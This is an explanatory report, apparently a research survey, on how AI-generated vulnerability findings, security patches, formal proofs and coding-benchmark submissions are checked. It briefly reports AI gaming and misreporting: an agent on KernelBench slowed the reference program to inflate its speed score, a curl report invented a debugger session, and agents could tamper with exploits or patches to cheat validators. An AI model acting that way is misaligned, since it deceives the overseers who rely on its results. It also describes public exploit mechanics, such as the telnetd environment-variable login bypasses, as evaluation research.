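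Apple told the Financial Times, which first reported the story, that it had introduced the cap because of "the growing volume of AI-generated security submissions across the industry". It said that researchers could request a higher quota at any time and confirmed that it had since contacted Bynario. Apple fixed the flaw on 27 July and credited Bynario's founder, Alfredo Pesoli, and two other researchers. The headline of TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* (2026) is therefore overstated. The timeline in Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* shows that the report reached Apple before the fix, but not how long the cap had delayed it.

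The cap that delayed this report had nothing to do with proof, though the case is sometimes told as a warning against strict rules on AI reports. Apple has a separate proof rule. Ticong writes that it requires a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept, and that Apple can pause a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated unvalidated AI submissions. Bynario had a working exploit. If Apple had exempted reports with a machine-checked proof from the cap, this one might have avoided the delay, as long as Apple had a suitable oracle. A crash test would not have been enough, because the attack corrupts no memory.

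### What remains to be done after a finding is confirmed

Anthropic's search of open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview and other models shows how much work is left once a finding has passed its checks. Six outside security firms reproduce the findings, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. By 2 November 2026 the campaign had reached these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
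|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without outside review, and the firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the reported findings.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But Anthropic prioritized findings of high and critical severity, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix.

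*Severity* has to be judged separately from validity. By May, the reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They found 90.6% valid but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%. Maintainers were stricter. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A team that took *V* from the model's rating would send too many findings to review.

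*Duplicates* accumulate while findings wait. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic also lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its own, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

Garrity doubted the confirmation rate because Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if the finding was wrong, if it duplicated a known issue, or if an edit to the details produced a new entry.

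Disclosure takes time as well. Before writing a report, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches. Anthropic also says it has not had the capacity to report many of the bugs it has confirmed.

*Repair* is the slowest stage. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic explained that the reports were recent and maintainers were overloaded. The share had risen to 12% by November, which supports the explanation that the reports were recent, but most of the flaws were still unpatched.

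Outside review may help get findings fixed. *SoK* calculates that maintainers had fixed 25% of the findings that a firm had reviewed and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly, although the two groups may also differ in severity and age. Evidence that a bug is real does not guarantee a fix. Syzbot automatically reports crashes in the Linux kernel, and 26% of its reports were fixed within 90 days. That figure predates the use of language models to search for bugs.

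### Required proofs as attack code

A proof of exploitability is a working attack, so a programme that requires one with every report builds up a collection of weapons. If the collection leaks, or a reporter publishes too early, attackers save themselves most of the work. Screen Sharing offers an example of the danger. On 6 August Apple fixed a related flaw, CVE-2026-65400, that let attackers log in without valid credentials. NHS England's *Exploitation of Critical Authentication Bypass Vulnerability in macOS Screen Sharing* (2026) warned that exploit code was public and that attackers were already using the flaw. (It is not the flaw that Bynario reported. Fitzl (2026), in *Inside the screensharingd Bugs*, notes that the two are easy to confuse.)

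Programmes limit the danger mainly by delaying publication. Maintainers usually get 90 days before details become public, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Anthropic also uses a ledger to show that it has each finding without revealing the details. It first publishes only a hash that covers the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a fingerprint of the proof. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the details, which anyone can check against the hash. Google's kernelCTF goes further and lets researchers keep exploits for unpatched flaws private.

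Keeping a proof secret protects less than it used to, because attackers with a model like Mythos Preview may not need the proof once a fix is out. Mythos Preview has built browser exploits within hours from public patches alone. Several people may also find the same flaw before a fix is out. *SoK* describes a case from October 2026 in which three parties had reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people who report bugs to treat any they find with a language model as already public.

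Public records do not yet show attackers moving faster overall. The median time from a CVE record to the first public exploit code was five days in 2026, up from one or two days from 2020 to 2025. These records leave out attacks that nobody noticed and exploits that nobody published, so they give only limited reassurance.

Programmes can reduce the hazard further by asking for the weakest proof that confirms a finding, as Mozilla does when it accepts a crash in Firefox. An attacker who stole the crashing input would still have to turn it into an exploit, and even Mythos Preview usually failed at that step on the browser benchmark.

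## Which security tasks allow a mechanical check?

Some real flaws lack a proof because nobody managed to write one, whereas other security claims cannot be proved in any form that a program could check. A single crashing input shows that a browser has a memory error, but no run of a program can show that a patch has closed every route to a flaw or that a particular government ordered a break-in.

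### Four conditions

A program can check a claim by running something if four conditions hold:

- The claim is that something exists, so one example settles it.
- The example has an effect that a program can observe, and nothing innocent causes the same effect.
- The validator can run the target safely, and its copy behaves like the real one.
- The people responsible for the target have agreed beforehand which rule an attacker must not break.

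An agent that reports a flaw claims that some input makes the program break a rule, and one run with that input proves it. Someone who calls the program safe claims that no input does this. Runs can refute that claim, but they can't prove it unless they cover every possible input. An input of only eight bytes has 2^64 possible values, and a machine that tried a million per second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs at once, but proving this means reasoning about the program instead of running it.

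The other conditions can be partly met. A delayed reply is weaker evidence of SQL injection than a canary, and a test copy may lack a setting that the flaw needs. If nobody has agreed on the rule, a proof can work without showing whether the behaviour is a flaw, as when Claude Mythos reported behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

| Task | Can a program check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
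| Memory errors | Yes | Sanitizers detect most violations, and the rules are the same for every program. |
| Injection of commands or database queries | Yes | The injected command can fetch a canary or cause a delay that the validator chose. |
| Cross-site scripting | Yes, with care | Code that runs in a browser leaves a clear signal, but the validator must control how the code got there. |
| Access to another user's data | Yes, once someone has marked the data | A program can see that a user read a record, but not whether the user was allowed to. |
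| Business rules | In part | A program can replay the actions, but the rule is often unwritten. |
| Denial of service | Usually | A crash after one request is clear. A slowdown may come from ordinary load, and someone must decide how slow is too slow. |
| Misconfiguration | In part | A program can read a setting exactly, but the danger depends on where and how people use the system. |
| Patch correctness | Only to reject a patch | One working attack proves a patch incomplete. Completeness is a claim about every input. |
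| Malware classification | In part | A program can record what a file does, but backup software and ransomware both rewrite files in bulk, and some malware does nothing while under observation. |
| Incident reconstruction | Only for details | Nobody can run the incident again. A program can confirm that a log contains an entry, but not that the log is complete. |
| Attribution of an attack | No | The claim is about people, and attackers can borrow tools and plant false clues. |

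In malware analysis, incident reconstruction and attribution, an agent mainly interprets traces that someone else left. Research on security agents also covers much of this work. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers and sorts the agents' uses into eleven categories. Agents that monitor systems or respond to incidents, for example, have to piece together logs, alerts and network traffic records.

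A program can still catch some hallucinations in such work. It could require an incident report to cite a log entry for each event and check that the entry exists. This would expose invented evidence, such as the debugger session in the curl report on HTTP/3, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from genuine entries. A security team could also stage a break-in and compare the agent's account with what the team did. That would measure how often the agent is right, but it would not show whether its account of any real incident is correct.

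### Redmine: a person supplies the missing rule

Dolan-Gavitt counts flaws in business rules and *insecure direct object references* as inherently difficult to validate automatically. An insecure direct object reference lets a user open someone else's record by changing an identifier in a request. If a user asks for invoice 1042 and the server returns it, the reply looks the same whether or not the invoice belongs to that user. With no crash or strange output to detect, a program needs to know which records each user may see.

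In XBOW's test of Redmine, the project management system, people supplied that knowledge when they planted canaries by hand. A canary in another user's private field amounts to a written rule that the agent's account may not read that field. The check then requires no understanding of Redmine. The claim is that some series of requests retrieves the canary, the agent has no legitimate way to get its value, and XBOW can run its own copy of the software. A flaw that had failed one of the four conditions now meets them all.

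People still have to use judgement, but they now judge a field before the search instead of a finding after it. This judgement can be wrong in two ways. If Redmine deliberately shows the marked field to every member of a project, any agent that looks there will bring back the canary, and the validator will accept a false finding. If a real flaw exposes only fields that nobody marked, the agent will have no canary to submit.

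A tester could check for unauthorised changes, which canaries can't reveal, by marking a record that only its owner may edit and having the validator inspect it after the attack. Antiproof similarly inspects a location where the attacker should not be able to write.

### Business rules and generated threat models

Suppose an online shop gives each customer a discount code, and an agent uses the same code twice on one order. A validator can repeat the order and confirm the lower price, but whether this is a flaw depends on what the shop intended. The shop may have meant each code to work once, or it may have meant to let customers combine discounts, and it may not have written the rule down.

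Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, writes that most of XBOW's checks are deterministic, but that the company validates complex business-logic findings "against a generated threat model". The validator therefore compares the agent's actions with a description of what the application should allow, and that description may be wrong.

A returned canary has almost no innocent explanation. A conflict between an action and a generated threat model is weaker evidence, because the threat model itself may be wrong and replaying the attack will not reveal that error.

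The base-rate problem applies to rules as well as findings, so even a fairly accurate set of rules can produce mostly false findings. Suppose a threat model contains 100 rules, of which 95 are right and five forbid something the application is meant to do. If the application violates two of the 95, a thorough agent will find both violations. It will also report violations of all five mistaken rules, because the application breaks them when it works as intended. The validator then accepts seven findings, of which two are real, so precision is 29% although 95% of the rules are correct.

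The risk grows if one model both writes the rules and searches for violations, because it may misread the application the same way twice. Ciccone advises companies thinking of building their own testing system to ask whether validation relies on the model that proposed the finding, although using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes.

Antiproof also relies on generated threat models, but less heavily. Most of the projects it scanned had no precise threat model, so Shakevsky and colleagues had language model agents infer one from each project's official documentation. People then reviewed every test environment. The oracles also test whether an attacker can do things that almost any project would forbid, such as running code on its server, so misunderstanding the application's purpose matters less than it does for a discount code.

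### Telnetd: stopping one exploit does not prove a repair

One working exploit is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but proving that a patch is correct requires showing that it blocks every exploit of that flaw. A flaw in telnetd, a program that lets people log in to a machine over the old Telnet protocol, shows how large this difference can be.

A Telnet client can send the server *environment variables*, named settings that a program passes on to the programs it starts. The telnetd server in GNU InetUtils put the variable `USER` into the command that started `login`, the program that asks for a password. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-24061*, an attacker could set this variable to `-f root`. `login` then took `-f` as an instruction to skip the password check and logged the attacker in as root. Shakevsky and colleagues write that this exposed more than 212,000 devices on the internet.

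The maintainers' fix stopped this trick. The original exploit would have failed against the repaired version, so a validator would have passed the patch. But clients could still set other variables.

On 5 February, Ron Ben Yizhak of the security company SafeBreach sent the maintainers a report, which Solar Designer (2026) reproduced in the mailing-list message *Re*. Ben Yizhak found that `login` looks for a file named `login.noauth` in the location given by the variable `CREDENTIALS_DIRECTORY`, and skips the password if the file contains the word "yes". An attacker with an ordinary account could create the file, connect through telnetd and become root. The flaw became CVE-2026-28372, which Vulners' *CVE-2026-28372* describes as privilege escalation. Shakevsky and colleagues trace it to insufficient checks in the first patch and say it was disclosed four weeks after the first flaw.

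The maintainers then added a line that removes `CREDENTIALS_DIRECTORY`. Another researcher, Justin Swartz, got past that too by setting three variables that control languages and character sets. These made `login` load a library from the attacker's folder with root privileges when it tried to print its prompt.

In *Re*, a reply in the same thread, Ben Yizhak (2026) repeated an earlier warning that the fix "will stop this exploit, but the main issue stays". Swartz recommended starting `login` with a fresh environment that contains only approved variables. Solar Designer had used such a list in a Linux version of telnetd in 2001. An approved list doesn't allow a mechanical check that the fix is complete, but a reviewer only has to judge a short list of variables instead of every variable that some library might one day read.

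The first fix still helped, because the original attack needed only a network connection, while both later ones required a way to put files on the machine. An incomplete patch can remove most of the danger, but the failed exploit alone does not show how much remains.

### How many patches pass the proof but fail closer review

AI agents now write many patches, and researchers often judge them by whether the supplied proof still works. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) applies a careful version of this test to 23 findings. The proof must succeed on the original program, fail after the patch, and succeed again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches passed. The test shows that the patch stopped the exploit, but the first telnetd fix would presumably have passed too, and the paper does not present the result as a measure of correctness.

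Four studies from 2026 looked further. One of them, *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), ran AI-written patches against the tests that developers had written alongside their official fixes. One case concerned `range()`, a PHP function that produces a list of values. The call `range(9.9, '0')` originally crashed. With the developers' fix, it returns ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. With the AI-written patch, it stops with an error because an argument "must be a string". The AI-written patch ends the crash and passes all the older tests, but it breaks a legitimate call.

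In *PatchBench* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues describe an AI agent's patch that leaves the flaw in place. The compiler of mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, must pack the arguments of a function call into a list if there are 15 or more. A wrong number in one condition made it skip this step, so another part of mruby later treated an ordinary value as a list and read outside its memory. The developers corrected the condition, while the agent added a check where the crash appeared. With the agent's patch, similar calls still crash through other routines, and some inputs now make the program compute with the wrong arguments without any error.

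Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, fuzzed patched programs for 12 hours, then gave the surviving patches to expert reviewers. The reviewers called a patch a "symptom fix" if it prevented the crash but left the underlying mistake in place. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, had a language model attack each patched program again.

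| Study | Patches that passed the supplied proof | Closer check | Share that then failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Patches from three repair tools that also passed existing tests | Developers' new tests | Over 40% |
| Shen and colleagues | About 207 by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Variants of the crashing input, existing tests and normal behaviour | 39% |
| Wang, Basque and colleagues | 174 by Codex with GPT-5.2 that also passed existing tests | Fuzzing, then expert review | 32% |
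| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 99 by Claude Haiku 4.5 | A new attack by the same model | 41% |

The similar percentages count different failures, so they should not be averaged. The PHP patch stops the crash but fails the developers' test, whereas every failure in the study by Iranmanesh and colleagues is an attack that still works. Shen and colleagues also chose hard cases, in which the right place for the fix does not appear in the crash report. Even so, in every study, roughly a third or more of the patches that passed the supplied proof failed the closer check.

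Security researchers at 1Password generated far more patches, but for only six vulnerabilities. eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reports that 26% of 6,080 attempts fixed the flaw completely. Another 54% left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both. Some of the prompts contained incorrect information, and success varied widely among the six flaws, so the 26% is a poor guide to the success rate on other software. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* puts the average cost of generating and validating a patch at $2 to $3. That figure excludes the cost of confirming that the patch fully closes the flaw.

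People write incomplete patches too. A 2025 survey of automated repair, also titled *SoK*, cites an earlier finding that about 7% of security patches do not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduce a new one. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities in their benchmark, Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote at least one exploit that still worked after the official fix. The benchmark is not a random sample. Maintainers might not regard all of these gaps as flaws, but they later closed 14 of them.

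### Attacking the patch

A working exploit against a patched program is executable proof that the patch is incomplete. P2Patch uses this proof in its repair process. One agent writes an exploit, and another writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then looks for a different exploit that defeats the patch. This repeats for up to four rounds, and the final patch must stop every exploit that succeeded.

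In P2Patch, a program rather than either agent decides whether an exploit worked. It runs the exploit and records the result as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Without the inconclusive category, a patch that prevents the product from compiling would appear to block every attack. P2Patch also undoes any changes that the attacker makes to the product or the patching agent makes to the exploits, since either would be an easy way to cheat.

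An official 2016 fix for plexus-utils, one of the Java libraries in PoC-Gym, shows what such an attacker can look for. It was meant to keep a malicious archive from writing outside the intended folder by checking that each file's full path began with the folder's path. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also begins with `/tmp/x/target`, so an archive could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name started with the intended folder's name. The developers corrected this more than nine years later by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

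The repeated attacks improved the patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested them against exploits that people had written separately and the agents never saw. The final patches blocked 85% of these exploits on average, compared with 78% for patches that the same model wrote in one pass. For exploits that survive the official fix, the share blocked rose from 42% to 63%. The cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09. In four runs, the attacker was still finding new exploits in the last permitted round. The researchers stress that a failed search does not prove that no exploits remain.

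A validator should also check that the patch preserves normal behaviour. AutoPatchBench (Meta, 2025) fuzzes patched programs and compares their internal workings with those of a correctly repaired version. Shen and colleagues compare final outputs instead, arguing that two correct programs can work differently inside. Both methods need a trusted repair, which does not exist for a newly discovered flaw, so a validator then has to rely on existing tests, fuzzing and further attacks.

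Incomplete patches can also make a validator reject a correct exploit, as apparently happened in CyberGym's rawspeed task. *PoCo* (2025), which tests smart contract exploits against developers' patches, warns of the same risk.

### Letting agents plant canaries and write rules

Dolan-Gavitt suggested, as future work, agents that plant canaries for business rules. Such an agent could read an application's documentation, create several accounts, fill them with realistic data and hide a canary in each private field. That would remove most of the manual work in the Redmine test and allow an automatic check for many flaws that expose other users' data.

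The validator would then depend on the planting agent's judgement about who is allowed to see each field. The planting agent would also have to hide the canaries from the agent that searches for flaws, so the two should not share notes or a workspace. A script could catch some mistakes before the attack by logging in as the attacker and visiting the ordinary pages. If a canary turns up, either the field is not private or the flaw is so obvious that a person should look at it immediately. The script would miss a mistake if the field appears only through a legitimate feature that it never tried.

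Agents could also write rules about actions, such as "one discount code reduces the price of an order at most once". Ideally, they would write these rules before the search, so that the rules can't be tailored to any finding. SmartPoC's model, by contrast, writes an assertion for each finding and can tailor it to the claim. People could also review the rules once for each application.

A team can also test its rules against recorded normal use, similar to CyberChainBench's replay of past transactions. A rule that ordinary customers break every day is probably wrong. In the example with five mistaken rules, discarding four of them this way would raise precision from 29% to 67%. Rare but legitimate actions would still cause false findings, and an attack hidden in the recorded traffic could lead the team to discard a good rule.

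These methods help when someone can state what each user may do and run the application to test it. They help little with attribution or reconstructing a past incident, because it is too late to plant a canary once the attacker has left. They also can't check whether a patch is complete, because there are unlimited ways to try to break even a perfect rule.

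## Does the approach work outside security?

A mathematical proof can settle claims that no number of runs can, such as that a patch is complete. A program can check the proof, so AI work in mathematics is easier to validate than most security claims. In algorithm design, ordinary software and science, a program can settle progressively less:

| Work | What the agent submits | What the validator runs | What acceptance establishes | What it leaves open |
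|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A statement and a proof in a formal language | A proof checker | The statement follows from the definitions and axioms | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Optimisation and algorithm search | A program or another candidate solution | A scoring program | The candidate earned this score on these inputs | Other inputs, and whether something better exists |
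| Software changes | A change to existing code | Tests | The tested behaviour is right | Untested behaviour, and whether maintainers want the change |
| Science and data analysis | Data, code and a conclusion | The same code again | The data and code give the reported numbers | Whether the data are genuine, the design is sound and the conclusion follows |

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A program at its core, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. This is about the shortest theorem it can check:

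```
theorem foo : 1 = 1 := rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, which tells Lean's kernel to compute both sides and compare them. If the statement were `1 = 2`, the kernel would reject the proof. Long proofs work the same way but have many more steps. An AI system can submit any number of wrong proofs without harm, because *f* in the precision formula stays close to zero however many times it tries.

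But the kernel checks a proof only against the statement submitted with it, so an agent could pass by proving something easier. Axiom Math's *verify proof* documents a tool that compares each submission with a reference statement. In its example, the tool rejects a valid proof of 1 = 1 because the reference statement is 2 = 2. It also rejects proofs that use extra axioms or contain `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof.

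Comparator, a similar tool, takes its target from a short challenge file. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* recommended that such files use nothing outside Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Reviewers then have only a few lines of unfamiliar text to read.

The checker can have bugs too. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, from which any theorem follows. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug did not affect Comparator, which they recommend for proofs that may be dishonest. Separating the check from the submitted code is as useful for proofs as it is for exploits.

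### Is it the right theorem?

A passed check is meaningful only if, in the words of Lean's reference manual, "the formal theorem statement corresponds to its intended informal meanings". Reviewers have to compare the two, as a result from December 2026 shows.

That month an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and the four-dimensional sphere is the analogous surface in five-dimensional space. The conjecture held that if a continuous, reversible map exists between a smooth space and this sphere, then so does a map that is smooth in both directions. A continuous, reversible map is not always smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) gives the example of y = x³, which is smooth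 and reversible, but its inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero.

A single space that matches the sphere continuously but never smoothly refutes the conjecture. Unlike a crashing input, such a space can't be confirmed by a run, since "never" covers infinitely many possible maps. The Lean proof rules them all out together. In simplified form, its statement is:

```
SmoothConjecture(n):
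  for every smooth n-dimensional space M,
    if M is homotopy equivalent to the n-sphere,
    then M is smoothly equivalent to the n-sphere

theorem: SmoothConjecture(4) is false
```

If the "if" line were missing, a four-dimensional doughnut would refute the conjecture, and Lean would accept that trivial proof too. A reviewer therefore has to check that every condition is present and has its usual meaning.

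Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) states the conjecture in its usual form, for spaces that are *homeomorphic* to the sphere, meaning that a continuous, reversible map connects the two. The Lean version requires only homotopy equivalence, a looser relation that also allows squashing, so a counterexample to it could in principle fail to disprove the usual conjecture. The difference is harmless here because Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that the two relations agree for four-dimensional spheres, and the Lean proof in any case constructs a space that is homeomorphic to the sphere. The Lean version also doesn't require the space to be compact, which roughly means finite in extent, but this changes nothing because any four-dimensional space that is homotopy equivalent to the sphere is compact.

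Judging such points requires a mathematician, but the statement is only a few lines long, compared with 327,902 lines of supporting code. GCY searched those lines and found no `sorry` and no added axioms. It also plans to review the definitions used inside the proof. That review should help people understand the argument, but the truth of the theorem doesn't depend on it as long as the final statement uses only standard definitions, because the kernel has checked that the rest of the code proves that statement.

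Lean's acceptance covers only this theorem. The six papers OpenAI released also argue that infinitely many such spheres exist and give the exact value of a related geometric quantity, but GeekRadar notes that both results are outside the Lean theorem. The lead paper reaches the main result by a different route from the Lean proof. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was excited that this route uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had helped to define, but the route had no Lean proof yet. Morrison set up a public repository to write one and invited readers to have their AIs work on it.

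The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much reading a proof checker can save. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as roughly 17 million lines of code. No paper explained the code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative declared both the statement and the proof correct, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*. Nobody could have read all the code in that time, but people could concentrate on the statement and let the checker's kernel verify the proof.

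Understanding the proof takes separate work. For an earlier result on the same problem, Claude supplied both a paper and a formal proof. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how two of the company's mathematicians studied the paper and wrote a concise note for experts, and two outside specialists examined it.

Turning the proof of a large result into Lean code used to take years, which limited the method to a few theorems. In September 2026, FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* announced a complete Lean proof of the three-dimensional case, based largely on a book of more than 500 pages. Mathematicians and AI agents did most of the work in half a month.

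### Proofs about software

Programmers can use the same method to prove that a program obeys a rule on every possible input. For the C function that used the first byte of a buffer as a position, the rule would be that the position always lies inside the buffer. Programmers could not prove this until somebody added the missing check.

The rule has to capture what people want, though. A sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule "the output is in order", so the rule must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A good rule for telnetd would have been much harder to write. Someone could have proved that, after the first patch, no value of the variable `USER` let a client skip the password, but attackers could still get in through other variables.

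A proof also applies only to the program as the formal language describes it. If that description leaves out something the real machine does, the program can still have a flaw that the proof doesn't rule out.

### Scoring programs

Many computing problems, such as speeding up a routine or improving a schedule, have no single right answer, but a program can run each answer an agent submits and score it. AlphaEvolve, a system from 2025, uses such scores to search for better programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, the scorer runs each version, and the better ones become the starting point for more proposals. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve among the systems with automatic scoring and notes that it improved results on mathematical and computing tasks.

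The same scorer can rank agents' answers regardless of how the agents arrived at them. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on training a model. On one task that involved generating screenshots, the best agent adapted an existing image model, while other high-scoring agents had a language model write a drawing program.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a typical scored task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The part in question decides whether two networks have the same structure. The scorer first compares the new program's answers with those of NetworkX, including on odd cases such as empty networks. It then times both programs on hidden pairs of random networks. If *rᵢ* is NetworkX's time on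 pair *i* divided by the new program's time, the submission passes when

(r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n) ≥ 5,000

This average, the geometric mean, lets a very fast case make up for a slow one. With two pairs, a program that was 25,000 times faster on one and 1,000 times faster on the other would barely pass.

Passing shows that the program is that fast on networks like those in the test, which have 300 points with exactly five links each. A program tuned to such networks might do much worse on a social network, where a few people have thousands of links. Passing also doesn't show that no faster program is possible, because that is a claim about every program anyone could write.

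An agent can also improve a ratio like *rᵢ* by slowing down the reference program, as one did on KernelBench. A scorer can prevent this by timing the reference separately, before any of the agent's code runs. FrontierML makes tampering harder by running submitted models on a machine with no network connection.

Luck can inflate a score even without cheating. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 programs that are all exactly as fast as the reference, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. The best of the 1,000 will appear about 6.5% faster, on average. Timing the winner again removes this bias, because the new error is independent of the one that made the program win. Replaying a canary exploit mainly guards against tampering, but here the second run is needed to correct for chance.

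Agents now beat expert work fairly often when a well-kept scorer checks the results. FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, deletes the code for the main contribution of each of 48 published computer science papers. An agent has five hours without internet access to write a replacement that outperforms the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks and Google's two best entries on 26 each, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (2026). A model may well have seen some of the deleted code in training, but reproducing it would only produce a tie. The deleted code ran on the paper's own workloads, so a win is weak evidence that the replacement would do well elsewhere.

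### Tests that fail before a change and pass after it

When an agent fixes a bug or adds a feature, a scorer usually runs tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from problems that people had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the old code, but not the tests, and submits a change. The benchmark accepts the change if two groups of tests pass:

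- tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the problem properly
- tests that pass both before and after the proper fix, to catch damage to other features.

CyberGym uses an official fix to judge an agent's input, while SWE-bench judges an agent's code change by running the tests that came with an official fix. If the change passes, the program behaves as those tests require. But the tests were written for one particular fix, so a different correct fix can fail them.

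OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) measured how often this happens in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that experts had already screened for bad tests. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found that 35.5% had tests that required details of the official fix, 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other faults, for a total of 59.4%.

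One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The official fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails before the tests check its behaviour. In another task, the official fix corrected three problems in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

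These are false rejects, and they are frequent. But the 59.4% applies only to a group of unusually difficult problems, not to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so faulty tests may have accounted for most of the gap between them and a perfect score.

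Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a new setting named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned this setting from the project's release notes. A model trained on the answer could pass tests that a capable programmer would fail without seeing it. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro.

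OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. This time the faults included tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, which cause false accepts. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and an AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken and passed.

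Maintainers still have to judge much that even good tests don't check. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. This figure allows for variation in maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. The result is therefore better evidence about the tests than about how useful those agents could have been with some guidance.

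### Would the maintainer merge it?

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes FrontierCode as the first benchmark to measure whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. Cognition, which makes the benchmark and the coding agent Devin, released version 2.0 in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

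The developers also wrote the grading criteria. Some are *blocking*, and a change that fails one scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria the change meets. Many criteria cover things that a good programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the request points to a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough agent should fix both. The incomplete telnetd patches would probably have failed a criterion like this.

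Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at release, 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These results suggest that current models still miss many unstated requirements. The scores are averages, so they aren't the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge.

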